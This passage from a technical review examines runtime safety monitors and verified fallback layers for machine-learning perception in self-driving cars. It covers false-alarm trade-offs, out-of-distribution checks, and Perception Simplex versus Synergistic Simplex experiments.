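As the quantile rises, each further reduction in missed violations brings more false alarms. For heading, moving from the median to the 0.95 quantile added about three false alarms per missed violation prevented, while the last step, from 0.975 to 0.995, added 14. For distance, the last step added 30. The F3-score weights a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm, so it falls slightly at the last step for both requirements. The highest quantile is still the better choice for a developer who considers a miss a hundred times as bad as a false alarm.

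The number of missed violations is misleading on its own. At the highest quantile, DeepAR missed 10 distance violations and TFT missed 17, but DeepAR raised 19,859 false alarms, five times as many as TFT. Seq2Seq's F3-score was only 2.6 percentage points below TFT's, but it missed 1,670 violations, about a hundred times as many as TFT.

False alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms in normal operation, where violations are much rarer than in these simulations. The test parts of the 1,996 runs contain roughly 80,000 one-second steps. At the highest quantile, the monitor therefore raised a false heading alarm in about 6% of the safe windows, or once every 17 seconds on average. If only one window in 10,000 contained a violation and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, those 10,000 windows would produce about 620 false alarms and at most one correct alarm.

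How serious a false alarm is depends on the fallback. Sharifi and his co-authors regard false alarms mainly as an inconvenience, since an unnecessary stop delays a flight. But a car that brakes hard for no reason on a highway may be hit from behind, so a false alarm can itself create a hazard. Developers could require two alarms in a row before braking, but at one forecast per second this would shorten the warning by a second. They could also have the car start with a milder response, such as easing off the accelerator, and brake only if the forecast gets worse.

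### Monitors that check whether the input is familiar

Many monitors do not predict hazards. An out-of-distribution monitor, for example, measures how much the current input differs from the component's training data, on the assumption that a network is less reliable on unfamiliar images. This kind of monitor needs neither a safety requirement nor a simulation of the whole car.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this type from two others that researchers often confuse with it, using the example of a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

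| Type of monitor | What it checks | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Whether conditions such as weather and position are within the stated limits | The network fails within those limits |
| Out-of-distribution | Whether the image resembles the training data | The network fails on a familiar kind of image |
| Out-of-model-scope | Whether this particular network is likely to be wrong, judging by its internal activity or its outputs | The network is wrong but behaves as usual |

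These monitors can also reject harmless inputs, because a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly. Even a monitor that detected every wrong output would not show which errors are dangerous, because that depends on the situation. In the braking example, a one-second delay is harmless at 10 m/s but hazardous at 20 m/s. If the images look the same at both speeds, a monitor that receives only images will either raise a false alarm at the lower speed or miss the hazard at the higher one.

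One remedy is to combine the check on the input with information about the situation. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated platoon, a line of vehicles that follow one another closely. A network reads speed-limit signs, and a statistical test called SafeML compares each image with the training images. A Bayesian network combines the test result with the vehicle's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the sensor data to calculate how likely each possible state of the system is. It then selects one of six states, which range from normal operation, through milder responses such as slowing down, to a fallback mode.

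SafeML tests the three colour channels of an image separately and flags the image as unreliable if any channel has a p-value of 0.01 or less. If the p-values are accurate, this flags between 1% and 3% of ordinary images, depending on how closely the channels are related. At ten images per second, that would be between 360 and about 1,070 false warnings an hour, so the developers would need to combine the results of several images before acting on them.

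Another approach, described in *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026), is to run different trained perception networks side by side and exclude any whose list of objects deviates too far from the others. A second monitor looks for objects unlike those in the training data. When it finds one, the car switches to software that groups lidar points and classifies them by size and shape, without machine learning. If that is not enough, the car makes an emergency stop or alerts a human operator in a control centre. The comparison can miss errors that all the networks share, for example if they were trained on similar images and all overlook the same unusual vehicle.

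### Pairing the component with a verified layer

A verified safety layer is a second, simpler system whose behaviour engineers can prove under stated assumptions. It runs alongside the trained component and takes over when the component's planned action would be unsafe. The correction by perception contract described earlier instead changes the trained component's output and leaves the usual controller in charge.

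Perception Simplex, an earlier design of this kind, protects a car against missed obstacles. Its safety layer uses lidar and geometry, and it is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ k × x + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Take the invented values k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 m. An obstacle half a metre high is then certain to be detected from 40 m away, and the car in the braking example can stop in time from 21.5 m/s. For an obstacle 0.3 m high, the distance shrinks to 20 m and the safe speed to 14.9 m/s. The guarantee therefore comes with a speed limit that depends on the smallest obstacle it has to cover.

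Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may stop for an obstacle beside the car's path. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the lane positions reported by the trained component. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores those further away. If the trained component plans an unsafe action, the safety layer sends it the obstacle's location and requests a new plan. The safety layer overrides the component only if the new plan is also unsafe.

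The experiment compared three versions in CARLA, using a parked obstacle that the trained component had been made to miss. Each version drove ten times in each situation.

| Version | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained component alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

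Even with only ten runs each, the difference between one completed route and seven is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.02 by Fisher's exact test). The car did not finish the route with either safety layer when the obstacle was in its own lane, because the runs ended once the car stopped. In a separate test with a different simulator and planner, requesting a new plan allowed the car to complete 29 of 39 runs. Bansal and colleagues did not test the two directions of communication together in one car.

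Using lane information from the trained component creates a new way to fail. If the component misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane, the safety layer may treat an obstacle straight ahead as harmless. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error alone leads to unsafe driving, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so without a safety layer, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. When both errors occur, the probability of unsafe driving is:

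- trained component alone: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂
- Perception Simplex: f₁
- Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

For example, with f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the three probabilities are 91%, 10% and 51%. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and point out that neither design guarantees safety when both errors occur. Whether the added risk is marginal depends on how often the two errors occur together. Their proof requires that neither function uses the other's output, but both use data from the same camera and lidar. Fog or glare could therefore cause both errors at once.

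The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. It does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road or errors such as misreading a traffic light. The experiments took place in clear daylight without other traffic.

If its assumptions hold, a verified layer can prevent collisions without a map of the hazard boundary, because it calculates a safe speed directly. A map could still help make the layer less cautious. Engineers chose the three lane zones by hand, and a boundary search could show at what speeds and distances an obstacle in the next lane endangers the car.
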